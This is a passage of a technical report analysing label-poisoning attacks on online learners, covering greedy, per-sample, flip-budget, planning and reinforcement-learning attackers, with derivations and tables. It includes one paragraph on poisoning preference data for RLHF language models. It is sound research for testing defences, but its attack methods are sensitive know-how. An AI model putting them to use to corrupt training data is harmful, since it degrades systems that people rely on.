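Dividing both sides of the greedy condition by g × η/D gives

(C × D/(g × η)) × a = (1 − d) × s.

An attacker with future weight g therefore behaves exactly like a correctly weighted attacker whose cost of action is C × D/(g × η). The exact policy has the same property. An attacker whose weight is too small acts as if the cost of action were higher than it is, but the true cost still applies to the label changes it makes.

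With C = 1, η = 0.02 × D and g = 1, the attacker counts only the next step and behaves as if the cost of action were 50. With very large batches, the learner reaches only d = 1/51, and the running cost falls from 0.5 to 0.481. The lowest possible running cost is 0.25, so the attacker achieves about 8 per cent of the possible reduction. The table covers other weights for the same relaxation time of 50 steps, again with C = 1 and small learning rates (all calculated here).

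| Future weight g | Cost of action it behaves as if it had | d, single samples | Running cost, single samples | d, very large batches | Running cost, very large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.446 | 0.02 | 0.481 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.219 | 0.17 | 0.361 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.140 | 0.33 | 0.278 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.133 | 0.67 | 0.278 |

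Halving or doubling the weight raises the running cost by no more than 12 per cent. This tolerance is typical of one-step lookahead. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, one-step lookahead is equivalent to one step of Newton's method starting from the approximate cost-to-go. Near the solution, a Newton step roughly squares the error, so a moderately wrong weight causes only a small loss. Using a weight of 40 instead of 50, as the discount factor of 0.995 implies, raises the steady-state cost with single samples by 1 per cent (calculated here).

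Setting the weight to 1 is a serious mistake, but an easy one to make, because "greedy" suggests an attacker that ignores everything beyond the next step, and Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested a greedy attacker without a tuned future weight, which did poorly. A coarse grid makes the problem worse. Against a fully trained learner in the one-dimensional example, the best action at g = 1 and x = 1 is about 0.02. On a grid with steps of 0.1, the nearest candidate is zero, so the attacker leaves the label unchanged (calculated here).

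*Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, 2026) reports that a myopic policy also underinvests in a problem without an attacker. A linear classifier receives a stream of unlabelled examples and must either predict each label, at a cost of 1 per mistake, or buy the label from an expert and train on it. The myopic policy buys a label only if that lowers the cost immediately. If a label costs more than 0.5, this policy never buys one, because even random guessing is wrong only half the time. At lower prices it still buys too few. A schedule optimised over the whole stream bought more labels early and had a lower total cost. The gap between the two policies grew with the price of a label. Label poisoning has the same structure, because the attacker incurs the cost at once and benefits over the following steps.

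Some greedy attacks need no future weight. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) also replaced an objective that depends on the whole future with a one-step substitute, but their attacker can flip a fixed number of labels per round, with no penalty for each flip. It ranks the available flips by how far they turn the gradient in the harmful direction, then makes the highest-ranked ones until the budget runs out. A future weight of 50 would multiply every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The proof that this choice is optimal covers only the one-step substitute, so it remains open whether saving flips for later rounds would do more damage.

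### Why one step is enough at small learning rates

In the steady state and at small learning rates, the greedy policy does as well as the best policy, even though other attackers can plan further ahead or know the future. The argument, worked out here for a linear learner with standard normal inputs, has three steps.

To hold the learner at distance d, any attacker must make the average of s × a equal to d, whatever it knows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a² is then at least d² divided by the average of s², and it reaches this minimum only if a is proportional to s. The running cost is therefore at least

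½ × (C × d² × P/(P + 2) + (1 − d)²).

The value of d in Result 3 minimises this expression, and the minimum is the greedy attacker's running cost. Because both terms are convex, an attacker that varies d by moving the learner back and forth has a running cost at least as high as one that holds d at its average.

Knowing future samples does not help the attacker when the learning rate is small, because the learner's position then reflects an average over a great many samples, and that average is the same for practically every stream. A clairvoyant attacker may know that a sample with a large gap will arrive in 20 steps, but it has no reason to act differently now, since another such sample will always arrive soon. It only needs to know how often each value of s occurs, and the greedy attacker's future weight already accounts for the average future.

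Fluctuations also average out in high-dimensional learners. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, studied online gradient descent as the number of inputs and the number of steps grow together. They describe the learner by a few summary quantities, such as the overlap between its weights and the teacher's. In this limit the random fluctuations of those quantities vanish and the learner follows a predictable path. Simulations at moderate sizes already agreed well with the theory. They also warn that choices that maximise progress at each step can be much better than a constant schedule but still not be optimal at the end of training. The greedy attacker avoids this problem only because its future weight is right for the steady state and only the steady state counts.

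A theorem of Bose and colleagues (2025) extends part of the result to larger learning rates. Any function of the learner's parameters gives an upper limit on the long-run average damage an adaptive attacker can do. The limit is the largest value, over all parameters and permitted actions, of the damage at one step plus the function's expected change over that step. It holds because the changes in the function cancel out over a long run. The function plays the role of the cost-to-go, so one that predicts future damage better gives a tighter limit.

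With the signs reversed, the same reasoning gives a lower limit on the label attacker's running cost. Choose the function (D/η) × m × (1 − d), where m = C / (C + (P + 2)/P) is the value of 1 − d at which the greedy attack settles. The quantity to minimise, in units of E, is then the average of

½ × C × a² − m × s × a + ½ × (1 − d)² + m × d.

The minimum is at a = m × s / C and 1 − d = m, and its value is m/2, which is again the greedy attacker's cost in the small-learning-rate limit. The expression no longer contains the learning rate, so at any learning rate, no attacker without knowledge of future samples can have an average running cost below ½ × C / (C + (P + 2)/P) (worked out here). For C = 1 and single samples, this bound is 0.125. It does not apply to clairvoyant attackers, because they can position the learner to suit samples that have not yet arrived.

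### Where the argument fails

At larger learning rates the learner no longer averages over many samples, and the greedy attacker does slightly worse. For the one-dimensional learner with η = 0.02, C = 1, single samples and a future weight of 50, numerical integration for this report gives long-run averages of 0.713 for d and 0.133 for the running cost, compared with 0.75 and 0.125 in the limit. So in this setting no attacker without knowledge of the future can improve on the greedy one by more than about 6 per cent.

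The learning rate η can be large even when the relaxation time is long. Updating on a single sample removes a share of roughly η of the learner's error on that sample, whatever the number of inputs. A learner with ten inputs and a relaxation time of 50 steps has η = 0.2, so one update removes about a fifth of that error (calculated here). Individual samples then matter much more than in the one-dimensional case, and an attacker gains more from knowing them in advance.

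Before the learner settles, the greedy attacker with weight D/η takes actions that are too large. The weight is correct once the learner has settled, but it overvalues progress while the learner is still far from the target, because the learner will soon be closer anyway. Against a fully trained learner with C = 1, the greedy attacker's average action starts at 1. Without discounting, the best plan starts at 0.71 for very large batches and 0.50 for single samples (calculated here, for small learning rates).

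With very large batches, the greedy attacker overshoots enough to do worse than the constant one. At a relaxation time of 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.995, its discounted total is 64.1, compared with 62.9 for a constant action of 0.5. Lowering the future weight to about 37 reduces the total to 62.6, marginally better than the tuned constant attacker's 62.7 (all calculated here). With single samples, the overshoot hardly matters. Even with a weight of 50, the greedy attacker's discounted total is about 41, ignoring fluctuations. A tester who tunes the future weight on simulated discounted totals, as Margiotta and colleagues do, should therefore expect a value below D/η and need not suspect an error.

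Cui and colleagues observed a comparable excess when they changed the objective to minimising only the final error with a fixed number of labels. The myopic policy bought labels for a broad range of examples early on and used up its budget before training ended. Under the original objective, the same policy had bought too few labels.

Non-linear learners have no single relaxation time, and neither does a linear learner whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If the variances in two directions are 1 and 0.1, a displacement that fades over 50 steps in the first lasts 500 in the second, so a future weight of 50 undervalues progress in the second direction tenfold (calculated here). A neural network has many such directions, and they change during training. The attacker can still simulate one update exactly, but it has to find the future weight by trial on simulated streams,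 and any single weight is a compromise between fast and slow directions.

The simple policy of acting in proportion to s also fails for neural networks, because the gap between the labels no longer determines how far an update moves the learner. In Cui and colleagues' example of label buying, the best myopic policy for a linear classifier is to buy labels for the examples closest to the decision boundary. For a network with two hidden units, the best myopic policy depended on the inputs to both units, and the examples it selected barely overlapped with those that a threshold on the network's output would have selected. An attacker that reuses the linear formula on a network could misjudge its samples just as badly, which is a good reason to use the grid despite the computation it requires.

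Correlations in the data matter only if they last long enough. If samples with large gaps arrive in runs of five and the relaxation time is 50 steps, the learner still averages over many runs and the argument roughly holds. If the runs last hundreds of steps, the greedy attacker's buffer reflects the average future rather than the samples about to arrive. The attacker will then push on a mediocre sample just before a long run of excellent ones, while an attacker that anticipated the run would have waited.

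## When the attacker controls only some labels or can only flip them

The greedy attacker of the previous section chooses one action for a whole batch and can set every label in it to any value. A dishonest crowd worker labels images one by one, receives only some of them and must choose from a list of classes. These differences in access can change the learner's final position severalfold, so a tester has to specify them before running a test.

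### One action per sample

With one action per batch, greedy attacks weaken as batches grow, because large and small gaps between clean and target labels average out. Margiotta and colleagues also analysed an attacker that gives each sample p its own action a_p. The perturbation cost then uses the batch average of the squared actions. A single sample supplies 1/P of the update and 1/P of this cost, so the batch size cancels when the attacker balances one against the other. With a future weight of D/η and a small learning rate, the policy is

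a_p = (1 − d) × s_p / C,

where s_p is that sample's squared gap between target and clean label, divided by E. This is the greedy policy for batches of one, applied to each sample separately. As before, the learner stops drifting when the average of s_p × a_p equals d. For normal inputs the average of s_p² is 3, so 3 × (1 − d)/C = d, and therefore

d = 1/(1 + C/3).

This is Result 4 of the paper, and P does not appear in it. At C = 1 the learner settles at d = 0.75 with a running cost of 0.125, whether batches hold one sample or a thousand. With batches of 100, an attacker restricted to one action per batch reaches only d = 0.505, at a running cost of 0.248 (both costs calculated here). Large batches therefore protect the learner only against an attacker that has to apply the same action to the whole batch. Someone who can edit labels can usually edit them individually, so one action per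 sample is the more realistic default.

Choosing a separate action for each sample takes more computation than choosing one for the whole batch. Changing one label shifts the learner, which slightly alters the benefit of changing another, so finding the exact greedy actions means solving P coupled equations. A joint search over a grid of 51 values for each of ten samples would cover about 10¹⁷ combinations. Treating the samples as independent reduces this to 510 candidates, ten times as many as for one action per batch (calculated here). Margiotta and colleagues showed that the error from this approximation is of the order of the learning rate.

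For a neural network, the attacker can avoid the grid if the learning rate is small. It computes the gradient of the expected nefarious cost once, on its buffer of past inputs, and multiplies it by the gradient of the network's output on each sample in the batch. That product, times the gap between the target and clean labels, measures how much a small action on that sample would reduce the next nefarious cost. The best action is proportional to this reduction (worked out here). The method needs one pass through the buffer and one gradient per sample, but it is unreliable when a single update changes the network a lot.

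### A share of each batch

Often the attacker can change the labels of only a fraction ρ of the samples. It may lack the time to process the whole stream, or the server in a federated system may add clean data of its own. Margiotta and colleagues let the attacker apply one action to ρP samples in a batch of P, while the other (1 − ρ)P keep their clean labels. Their attacker does not know about the clean samples, so it plans as if its own samples were the whole batch.

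Let s be the average of s_p over the samples it controls. The policy is still a = (1 − d) × s / C, but the poisoned labels now supply only a share ρ of the update, while every sample pulls the learner back towards the clean function. The drift stops when

ρ × (average of s × a) = d.

For normal inputs the average of s² over ρP samples is 1 + 2/(ρP). Inserting the policy gives (1 − d) × (ρ + 2/P) / C = d, and solving for d gives Result 5:

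d = 1/(1 + C × P/(ρP + 2)).

With P = 100 and C = 1, d is 0.505 if the attacker controls every label (ρ = 1) and 0.107 if it controls a tenth of them (ρ = 0.1). For large batches the formula is close to 1/(1 + C/ρ), so controlling only a tenth of the labels has about the same effect as raising the cost of action tenfold. Simulations with these values of P and C matched the formula closely, and a logistic regression classifier trained on MNIST digits showed a similar dependence on ρ.

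Whether the attacker's ignorance of the clean samples hurts it depends on how the tester computes the perturbation cost. At ρ = 0.1 its average action is 0.89, so it nearly replaces the labels it controls, yet the learner hardly moves. If the perturbation cost is ½ × C × E × a² regardless of how many labels change, the running cost is 0.877, well above the 0.5 of no attack. An attacker aware of the dilution would multiply its future weight by ρ, accept d = 0.012 and have a running cost of 0.494. But if the tester counts the perturbation cost per changed label, so that it is also multiplied by ρ, the ignorant attacker's policy is already the best one and its running cost is 0.446 (all calculated here). A tester who tunes the future weight on simulated streams should include the clean samples in the simulation.

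Result 5 also places no limit on the action. If the attacker cannot push a label past the target, a is at most 1. The average of s × a is then also at most 1, so the learner's average position can't exceed ρ, however small the penalty on label changes. The table compares this ceiling with the formulas for P = 100 and C = 1. The column for one action per sample uses d = 1/(1 + C/(3ρ)), which follows from the same argument as Result 4. Apart from the Result 5 formula, these are this report's own calculations.

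| Share of labels controlled, ρ | d, one action per batch | d, one action per sample | Highest average d if a ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.342 | 0.600 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.231 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.01 |

When they control only a small share of the labels, both kinds of attacker rely on overshooting to reach the distances the formulas predict. An attacker that controls a random minority of the labels and cannot overshoot cannot move a linear learner's average weights more than halfway to the target.

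A federated experiment shows a similar majority effect when the attacker's share is measured in relevant labels rather than in clients. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on sketches held by ten clients, and had the malicious clients relabel all their circles as donuts. With three malicious clients, the model classified 12.6 per cent of circles as donuts after 50 rounds, and the figure was still rising. With five, it was 0.6 per cent, the same as with none. The three clients happened to hold 64 per cent of all circle sketches, and the five only 21 per cent. Each result comes from one run, and the clients reuse their data in every round, so they are not online learners in the strict sense. Still, a tester should report what share of the relevant labels the attacker controls, because the share of participants can be quite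 misleading.

In Bose and colleagues' model, the attacker reaches the learner only with a fixed probability at each step, which represents a small hostile fraction of a large population of users. A label attacker that reaches single samples with probability 0.1, and sees each sample before acting, moves a linear learner to d = 0.231 at C = 1. If it had to choose its action before seeing the sample, it could no longer favour samples with large gaps, and the learner would reach only d = 0.091 (calculated here).

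### Flipping whole labels under a budget

An attacker can either flip a class label, such as cat or dog, or leave it, but cannot change it by a small amount. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi studied this case in a 2025 paper, revised in 2026. In each round, their attacker has write access to a fraction k of the training examples and may flip the labels of at most a fraction b of those, so its overall budget is k × b.

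Planning the flips for a whole run is a combinatorial problem. An attacker who may flip 5 of 50 labels in each round has 2.1 million choices per round and about 10⁶³ plans for ten rounds (calculated here). El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi therefore rank flips one round at a time, by how far each turns the learner's next gradient step in the harmful direction.

For logistic regression, the attacker can easily work out the effect of flipping a label. The learner predicts a probability p that an example with input x belongs to class 1, and a step on that example moves the weights in proportion to (y − p) × x, where y is the label, 0 or 1. Flipping y from 0 to 1 adds x to the step, and flipping it from 1 to 0 subtracts x, whatever the current weights are. The attacker gives each example a score, the inner product of x with the direction in which clean training would move the weights. Flipping a 1 to a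 0 sets the learner back by the score, and the opposite flip sets it back by minus the score. If the attacker has a target model, it instead measures how far each flip would move the weights towards the target's.

Suppose clean training would move the weights in the direction (2, 1), and the attacker controls four examples in a larger batch. The numbers in this example were calculated for this report.

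| Example | Input x | Clean label | Score | Setback to the learner from a flip | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2nd |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | 0 | −3 | 3 | 1st |
| 3 | (0.5, −2) | 1 | −1 | −1 | never flip |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3rd |

With a budget of two flips, the attacker flips examples 2 and 1. If the learner's weights are still zero, every p is 0.5, and these flips change the four examples' total contribution to progress in the clean direction from 2.5 to −2.5. Flipping example 3 would help the learner, so an attacker with a budget of four should use only three flips.

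The proof in the 2025 appendix, as worded, orders examples by the score itself, lowest first. Taken literally, this picks example 2, skips example 3 because its label is already 1, then flips example 4 instead of example 1, for a total setback of 4 instead of 5. The multi-class pseudocode in that version has the same flaw, since it ranks examples by the value of their best new label and not by the improvement over the present one. An implementation of the attack should rank by improvement.

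Choosing flips by that ranking is optimal in each round if the server averages the clients' gradients. The flips' effects on the average add up, and no flip changes the effect of another in the same round, so the flips with the largest effects make the best set. There is no such proof for the whole run, because flips in one round change the weights in the next, and with them the clean direction and every score. The objective also concerns the gradient's direction, and the set of flips that turns the gradient furthest may not reduce accuracy the most. If the server takes a median instead of a mean, the effects no longer add up and the proof does not apply.

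On a fixed dataset, the long-run problem has a simpler form, though it remains combinatorial. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers language models trained on pairs of answers, with each pair labelled by which answer people preferred. As in logistic regression, flipping a label changes the gradient by an amount that does not depend on the model's parameters. For training to end at a chosen target model, the attacker needs a set of flips whose total change cancels the clean gradient at that target. Each label is either flipped or not, and exact cancellation may be impossible, so the attack also counts as successful if it leaves only a small residual. An attacker on a stream cannot set up this calculation because it doesn't know the future examples.

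### What the flipping experiments found

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi trained logistic regression on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for 200 epochs and averaged the results over six runs. The attacker saw the current parameters, received a new random subset of examples each time and started again from clean labels. In the ten-class tasks, the target model assigned every image to the class after the correct one. With an overall budget of 5 per cent of the dataset, the attacker lowered test accuracy by 10 to 19 per cent. The standard deviation of test accuracy was about 0.1 with ten classes and 0.02 with two, so a single run is unreliable.

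Optimised flips did more damage than random ones at similar budgets. The margin was smaller in some settings where input lengths varied widely, because long input vectors dominate the ranking even if they point in a less harmful direction. Random flipping is the right baseline for flips, as the constant attacker is for graded actions, because the comparison shows how much of the damage comes from choosing the examples. If the inputs' component along the clean direction is normally distributed and the clean labels follow its sign, flipping the most damaging tenth of the labels has 2.6 times the one-round effect of flipping a random tenth (calculated here).

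The 2026 revision added two-layer networks and two servers designed to resist outliers. One server takes the median of each gradient coordinate, and the other discards the highest and lowest 10 per cent of values before averaging. The same ranking worked against both, and its effect approached that of an established attack in which malicious clients submit made-up gradients. But the tested budgets ran from 5 to 45 per cent, and above 10 per cent the trimming removes too few values to exclude all the malicious clients.

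These learners passed over their data many times, so the percentages do not carry over directly to an online learner, but the experiments show that an attacker can do serious damage without graded labels or altered inputs. Against the linear learner, too, being limited to whole flips weakens the attacker fairly little. At C = 1 with single samples, an attacker that can only leave a label or replace it with the target label changes about 22 per cent of the labels and reaches d = 0.67, at a running cost of 0.161. With graded actions it reaches 0.75 at a running cost of 0.125 (calculated here, for small learning rates).

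### Write access against flips per worker

Doubling the number of workers an attacker controls raises k × b as much as doubling the flips each worker makes, but the two changes affect the learner differently. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe an interplay between the number of workers and the flips per worker. The ranking rule explains the direction of this interplay within a round, because an attacker that chooses the same number of flips from a larger pool does at least as well.

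The table shows how large the difference can be for the linear learner, calculated here for normal inputs and large batches. A flip replaces the clean label with the target label, and the attacker flips the labels of the controlled samples with the largest gaps. In every row, the attacker changes 10 per cent of all labels.

| Labels the attacker can reach | Share of those it flips | Relative distance d |
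|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.10 |

The last attacker has no choice to make and does no better than random flipping. An attacker with access to every label can bring the learner halfway to the target by flipping about 12 per cent of them, whereas random flips would have to cover 50 per cent. The advantage is this large because the labels here are numbers, and the samples with the largest gaps have both large labels and large inputs, whereas samples with class labels would differ only in their inputs.

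Saying that "the attacker flips 10 per cent of the labels" does not define a test, because the harm also depends on how the flips are spread across workers and whether the workers coordinate. Many workers who each lie occasionally are more dangerous than a few who always lie, provided that someone who knows the learner's parameters coordinates them. If the workers act separately, each can rank only its own labels, and they lose part of this advantage.

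### A price per change or a hard cap

Margiotta and colleagues penalize the attacker for changing labels, so it holds back when a batch offers little gain and when the learner is already close to the target. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi cap the flips instead, which gives the attacker no reason to save them, so it makes every harmful flip the cap allows, including nearly useless ones.

The best attack depends on whether the cap applies to each action or to their total. If the attacker has a limit on the sum of squared actions and can divide it freely among samples, the best action on each sample is proportional to that sample's effect, as it is under the quadratic penalty. The penalty's weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived this rule for a different problem,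 in which the learner trains on a fixed record of past decisions and the attacker adds noise to that record. They compared it with an attack that targets influential samples but has the same maximum change for each. On a simulated walking robot, one learning algorithm scored 3,718 without an attack, 929 under the attack with equal limits and 681 under the attack with a shared limit. Qiu and colleagues write that the attack with a shared limit did more damage in every configuration, but their results show this in 27 of 28.

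The equivalence lets testers compare attackers without choosing a value for C, by allowing each attacker the same average squared action and recording how far it moves the learner. On single samples at C = 1, the greedy attacker has an average squared action of 0.1875 and reaches d = 0.75, while a constant attacker with the same average reaches d = 0.43 (calculated here).

A cap on flips in each round prevents the attacker from saving flips for a better moment. If samples arrive one at a time and the attacker may flip only every tenth label, a linear learner ends up at d = 0.10. If the attacker may choose which tenth of the stream's labels to flip, the learner reaches 0.44 (calculated here). Testers should therefore report whether unused flips carry over.

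A cap on the total number of poisoned examples in the stream, like Wang and Chaudhuri's budget of K, suits a short run or an attack timed for one moment. An attack under such a cap does not change the steady state, because the effect of each flip on the online learner fades after a few relaxation times. Similarly, Hu and Duan proved that if the attacker can poison only a fixed number of tasks in their sequences, a defender can guarantee convergence by comparing consecutive updates and rejecting suspicious tasks, even when the size of each change is unlimited. That guarantee is lost if the attacker can poison a constant share of the tasks with changes of unlimited size, even for noise that averages out to zero.

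A tester can also choose the damage in advance and count the label flips an attack uses to cause it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a greedy procedure that repeatedly flips the label that most reduces the predicted class's lead over a chosen rival, until the prediction changes. The number of flips any attack uses is only an upper bound on the smallest number needed, since a better choice of labels might need fewer.

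A penalty C for changing labels suits labels that can take many values, such as ratings or sensor readings, and attackers who lose something with every change. Nobody can observe C, so results at a single value mean little, and the tester should report results for a range of values. A cap on changes works better when something countable limits the attacker, such as the number of accounts or workers it controls, because the system's owner can compare that number with its own records.

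## Attackers that plan ahead or learn a policy

The greedy attacker represents the future by a single number, the future weight. A formula gives this number for a linear learner, but for a neural network the attacker has to find it by trial and error, and any single value is a compromise. An attacker with more computing power can avoid this problem by simulating the next steps each time a batch arrives, or by learning from experience what each action is worth in the long run.

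### Planning by model predictive control

In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The method is common in the car, aerospace and petrochemical industries. Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned it into an attack that repeats the following steps for every incoming example.

1. Add the clean example to a pool of all the clean examples so far. The pool serves as the estimate of the data distribution.
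2. Draw examples at random from the pool to make one simulated future. With the real current example, this gives a sequence of h examples.
3. Starting from the learner's real parameters, search for the h actions that minimise the discounted sum of running costs over this sequence. The learner's update rule gives the parameters at each simulated step.
4. Apply the first action to the real example and discard the others.

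The attacker thus solves the clairvoyant attacker's problem on simulated data. It plans later actions to exploit simulated examples that will never arrive, but this does little harm because it never carries those actions out and uses them only to estimate the value of the first action.

Zhang and colleagues found that one simulated future was enough, although averaging over many would give a better estimate. A calculation for the linear learner suggests why. The simulated examples determine how much weight a plan gives to the future. With batches of one and a relaxation time of 50 steps, this weight varies from plan to plan by about 17 per cent at h = 80 and about 33 per cent at h = 20, but the variation adds only 2 to 3 per cent to the running cost in both cases (calculated here).

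### How far ahead to plan

The horizon h is the number of running costs included in the plan, beginning with the current one. Zhang and colleagues note that their planning attacker reduces to their greedy attacker when h = 1. When the nefarious cost depends on the parameters before the update, as in the label model, an attacker with h = 1 never changes a label, because its plan includes none of the benefit. With h = 2, it becomes a one-step attacker whose future weight equals the discount factor, which is close to 1. As h grows, the plan includes more of each action's later effects.

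The table shows where a linear learner settles if the attacker replans at every step. All entries were calculated for this report, assuming C = 1, a relaxation time of 50 steps, no discounting, and an average over many simulated futures. Running costs are in units of E.

| Horizon h | d, single samples | Running cost, single samples | d, very large batches | Running cost, very large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
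| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.446 | 0.02 | 0.481 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.239 | 0.14 | 0.377 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.24 | 0.315 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.128 | 0.40 | 0.261 |
| 80 | 0.73 | 0.125 | 0.46 | 0.252 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

To get most of the available benefit, the attacker needs to plan at least about one relaxation time ahead. With a shorter horizon it acts too cautiously, because each plan ends before its early actions have produced enough benefit to justify them.

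The experiments on real data fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues used h = 80 on seven datasets and h = 20 on the other three, where planning was slower. With h = 80, the planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one. With h = 20, it only partly adopted the strategy of accepting high early costs to reduce later ones, and its behaviour lay between greedy and optimal. Their discount factor was 0.99, so the first 80 steps carry about 55 per cent of the total discounted weight of an endless attack, and the first 20 carry about 18 per cent (calculated here).

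Instead of planning further ahead, the attacker can multiply the last nefarious cost in the plan by D/η and average it over many inputs. This brings a linear learner to the right distance for any h of 2 or more (derived for this report, without discounting). The tuned greedy attacker is the h = 2 case of this rule. A tester limited to short plans should use this weight, and should expect the tuned greedy attacker to do better than a short plan without it.

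As h grows, the planning attacker can approach the best policy for an attacker that knows the distribution but not the stream. It doesn't become clairvoyant at any h, because the future examples it plans with are still invented. For slow linear learners, this policy and the clairvoyant one are nearly the same, by the earlier averaging argument.

### Actor-critic reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trying actions and recording what they lead to. Here the state is the learner's current parameters and the incoming batch, and the action is a. Both founding papers that used reinforcement learning use an actor-critic method, which trains two neural networks together. The actor maps the state to an action. The critic takes a state and an action and estimates the discounted sum of all running costs from that point on, assuming the actor chooses every later action.

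During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the actor's choices so that it tries different actions. After each step it stores the state, the action, the running cost and the next state. It then adjusts the critic towards a target equal to the running cost plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state.

Suppose the one-dimensional learner has weight 1 and input 1, and the action is 0.5. The running cost is 2.5 and the next weight is 0.98. If the critic's estimate for the next state is 200 and γ is 0.995, the target is 2.5 + 0.995 × 200 = 201.5. If the critic had estimated 210 for the original state and action, that estimate would move down towards 201.5 (calculated here). Over many such corrections, the critic's estimates for actions come to reflect the distant costs they cause. Meanwhile, the algorithm adjusts the actor to shift its action in each state in the direction that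 lowers the critic's estimate.

Neither adjustment uses a formula for the learner's update. A planning attacker has to calculate how the learner would respond to actions the attacker has never taken, but the critic only has to fit recorded outcomes, so the learner could be software that the attacker can run but whose code it can't read.

The drawback of learning a policy is a difficult estimation problem. In the one-dimensional example, changing one label from 1 to 0 adds 0.5 to the attacker's total and takes about 1.6 off it later, a net gain of 1.1. The discounted total without any attack is 400. The critic therefore has to detect differences between actions that are less than 0.3 per cent of the quantity it estimates (calculated here). The greedy attacker avoids this problem because it calculates the effect of its action directly.

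Zhang and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. Margiotta and colleagues (2023) used its successor, twin delayed DDPG (TD3). In DDPG, the actor tends to drift towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. TD3 counters this by training two critics and using the lower of their two estimates. It also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds noise to the actions in the critics' targets.

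### Practising on a simulator

In *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023), an attacker controlling malicious devices in a federated system trains its policy in a simulator, using TD3 or a similar algorithm, and then uses the policy in the real system. The paper considers training directly on the real system unlikely to work in practice because the devices get too few opportunities to attack and too little feedback. To build the simulator, the attacker has to know the server's defence, the local training method, the number of devices and how often the server selects them, but not the honest devices' data.

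The founding papers also trained their attack policies beforehand. Zhang and colleagues trained DDPG once, on a simulated stream drawn from the 1,000 clean examples available before the attack, and then kept the policy fixed for all 300 steps, but the planning attacker could keep adding examples to its pool. Margiotta and colleagues calibrated the TD3 policy on past observations.

Zhang and colleagues list as an advantage of DDPG that it also applies when the attacker doesn't know the update rule. Their experiments did not test this, because the simulator contained the correct rule. An attacker that doesn't know the rule would need either a copy of the learner that it could run many thousands of times or a model of the learner fitted to observations, and errors in that model would carry over to the policy. When a tester reports a reinforcement-learned attack as "black-box", readers should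 check what the policy was trained on.

A policy trained once also keeps responding as it did in the simulator, even if the learner's learning rate changes or the defender adds a filter. The planning attacker can account for such a change in its next plan. This difference would matter little in the published experiments, in which nothing changed during the attack.

### Why a network's parameters are too much to observe

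For a linear learner with ten inputs and batches of one, the policy receives 20 numbers, the ten weights and the ten inputs. Giving the policy every weight becomes impractical when the learner is a neural network. A two-layer network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 78,500 weights, not counting biases. If the policy's own first layer had 256 units, that layer would need about 20 million weights to take them all as input (calculated here). The policy would also have to learn from experience which of the learner's weights matter.

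Many parameter settings also describe the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged but gives the actor a different input, so the actor has to learn separately that both states call for the same action.

In their neural-network experiments, Margiotta and colleagues therefore gave the TD3 agent only the learner's read-out (last-layer) weights, not its other parameters. In the example above, this reduces 78,500 numbers to 100. But two networks with the same last layer and different earlier layers can compute different functions and respond differently to the same poisoned label, and the agent cannot distinguish them from the last layer alone. The greedy attacker in the same comparison uses a complete copy of the learner, so a poor result for TD3 on a network may be due to its limited observations and is weak evidence against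 reinforcement learning in general.

Giving the policy a few summary numbers might be better. For a linear learner between the clean and target functions, the greedy action at small learning rates depends only on d and s, regardless of the number of weights. The attacker can calculate both from its buffer of inputs and the two sets of labels. For networks, the policy might use the summary quantities that Mignacco and Mori use to track online gradient descent. They solved control problems directly on those quantities, but for the purpose of training a network well, so it is not yet known whether the same summaries would be enough for an attacker.

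### What planning and training cost

DDPG training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments took 24 hours on one desktop processor, an Intel Core i7-6800K. To make the comparison fair, they chose the planning horizon so that all 300 steps of an attack took no more than 24 hours in total. They therefore used only h = 20 for the three logistic regression datasets with the most features.

| Attacker | Before the attack | At each step of the attack |
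|---|---|---|
| Planning (Zhang and colleagues) | no training | up to 4.8 minutes on average, calculated here |
| DDPG (Zhang and colleagues) | 24 hours of training | one evaluation of the actor |
| TD3 (Margiotta and colleagues) | training episodes of 40,000 learner steps, with policy updates every 100 steps | one evaluation of the actor |

The two attackers take the same total time, but the planner computes during the attack, while the DDPG policy is trained beforehand. Planning takes nearly five minutes per example, so it is useless against a stream that delivers one every second. On a stream of 3,000 steps it could take ten days, while the DDPG policy would still need only its 24 hours of training. But a policy trained for one target and one cost of action, C, may not suit another. Testing five values of C against two targets would mean ten training runs, or ten days on that processor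 (both calculated here). A faster processor would shorten all these times, but the planner would still have to compute during the attack.

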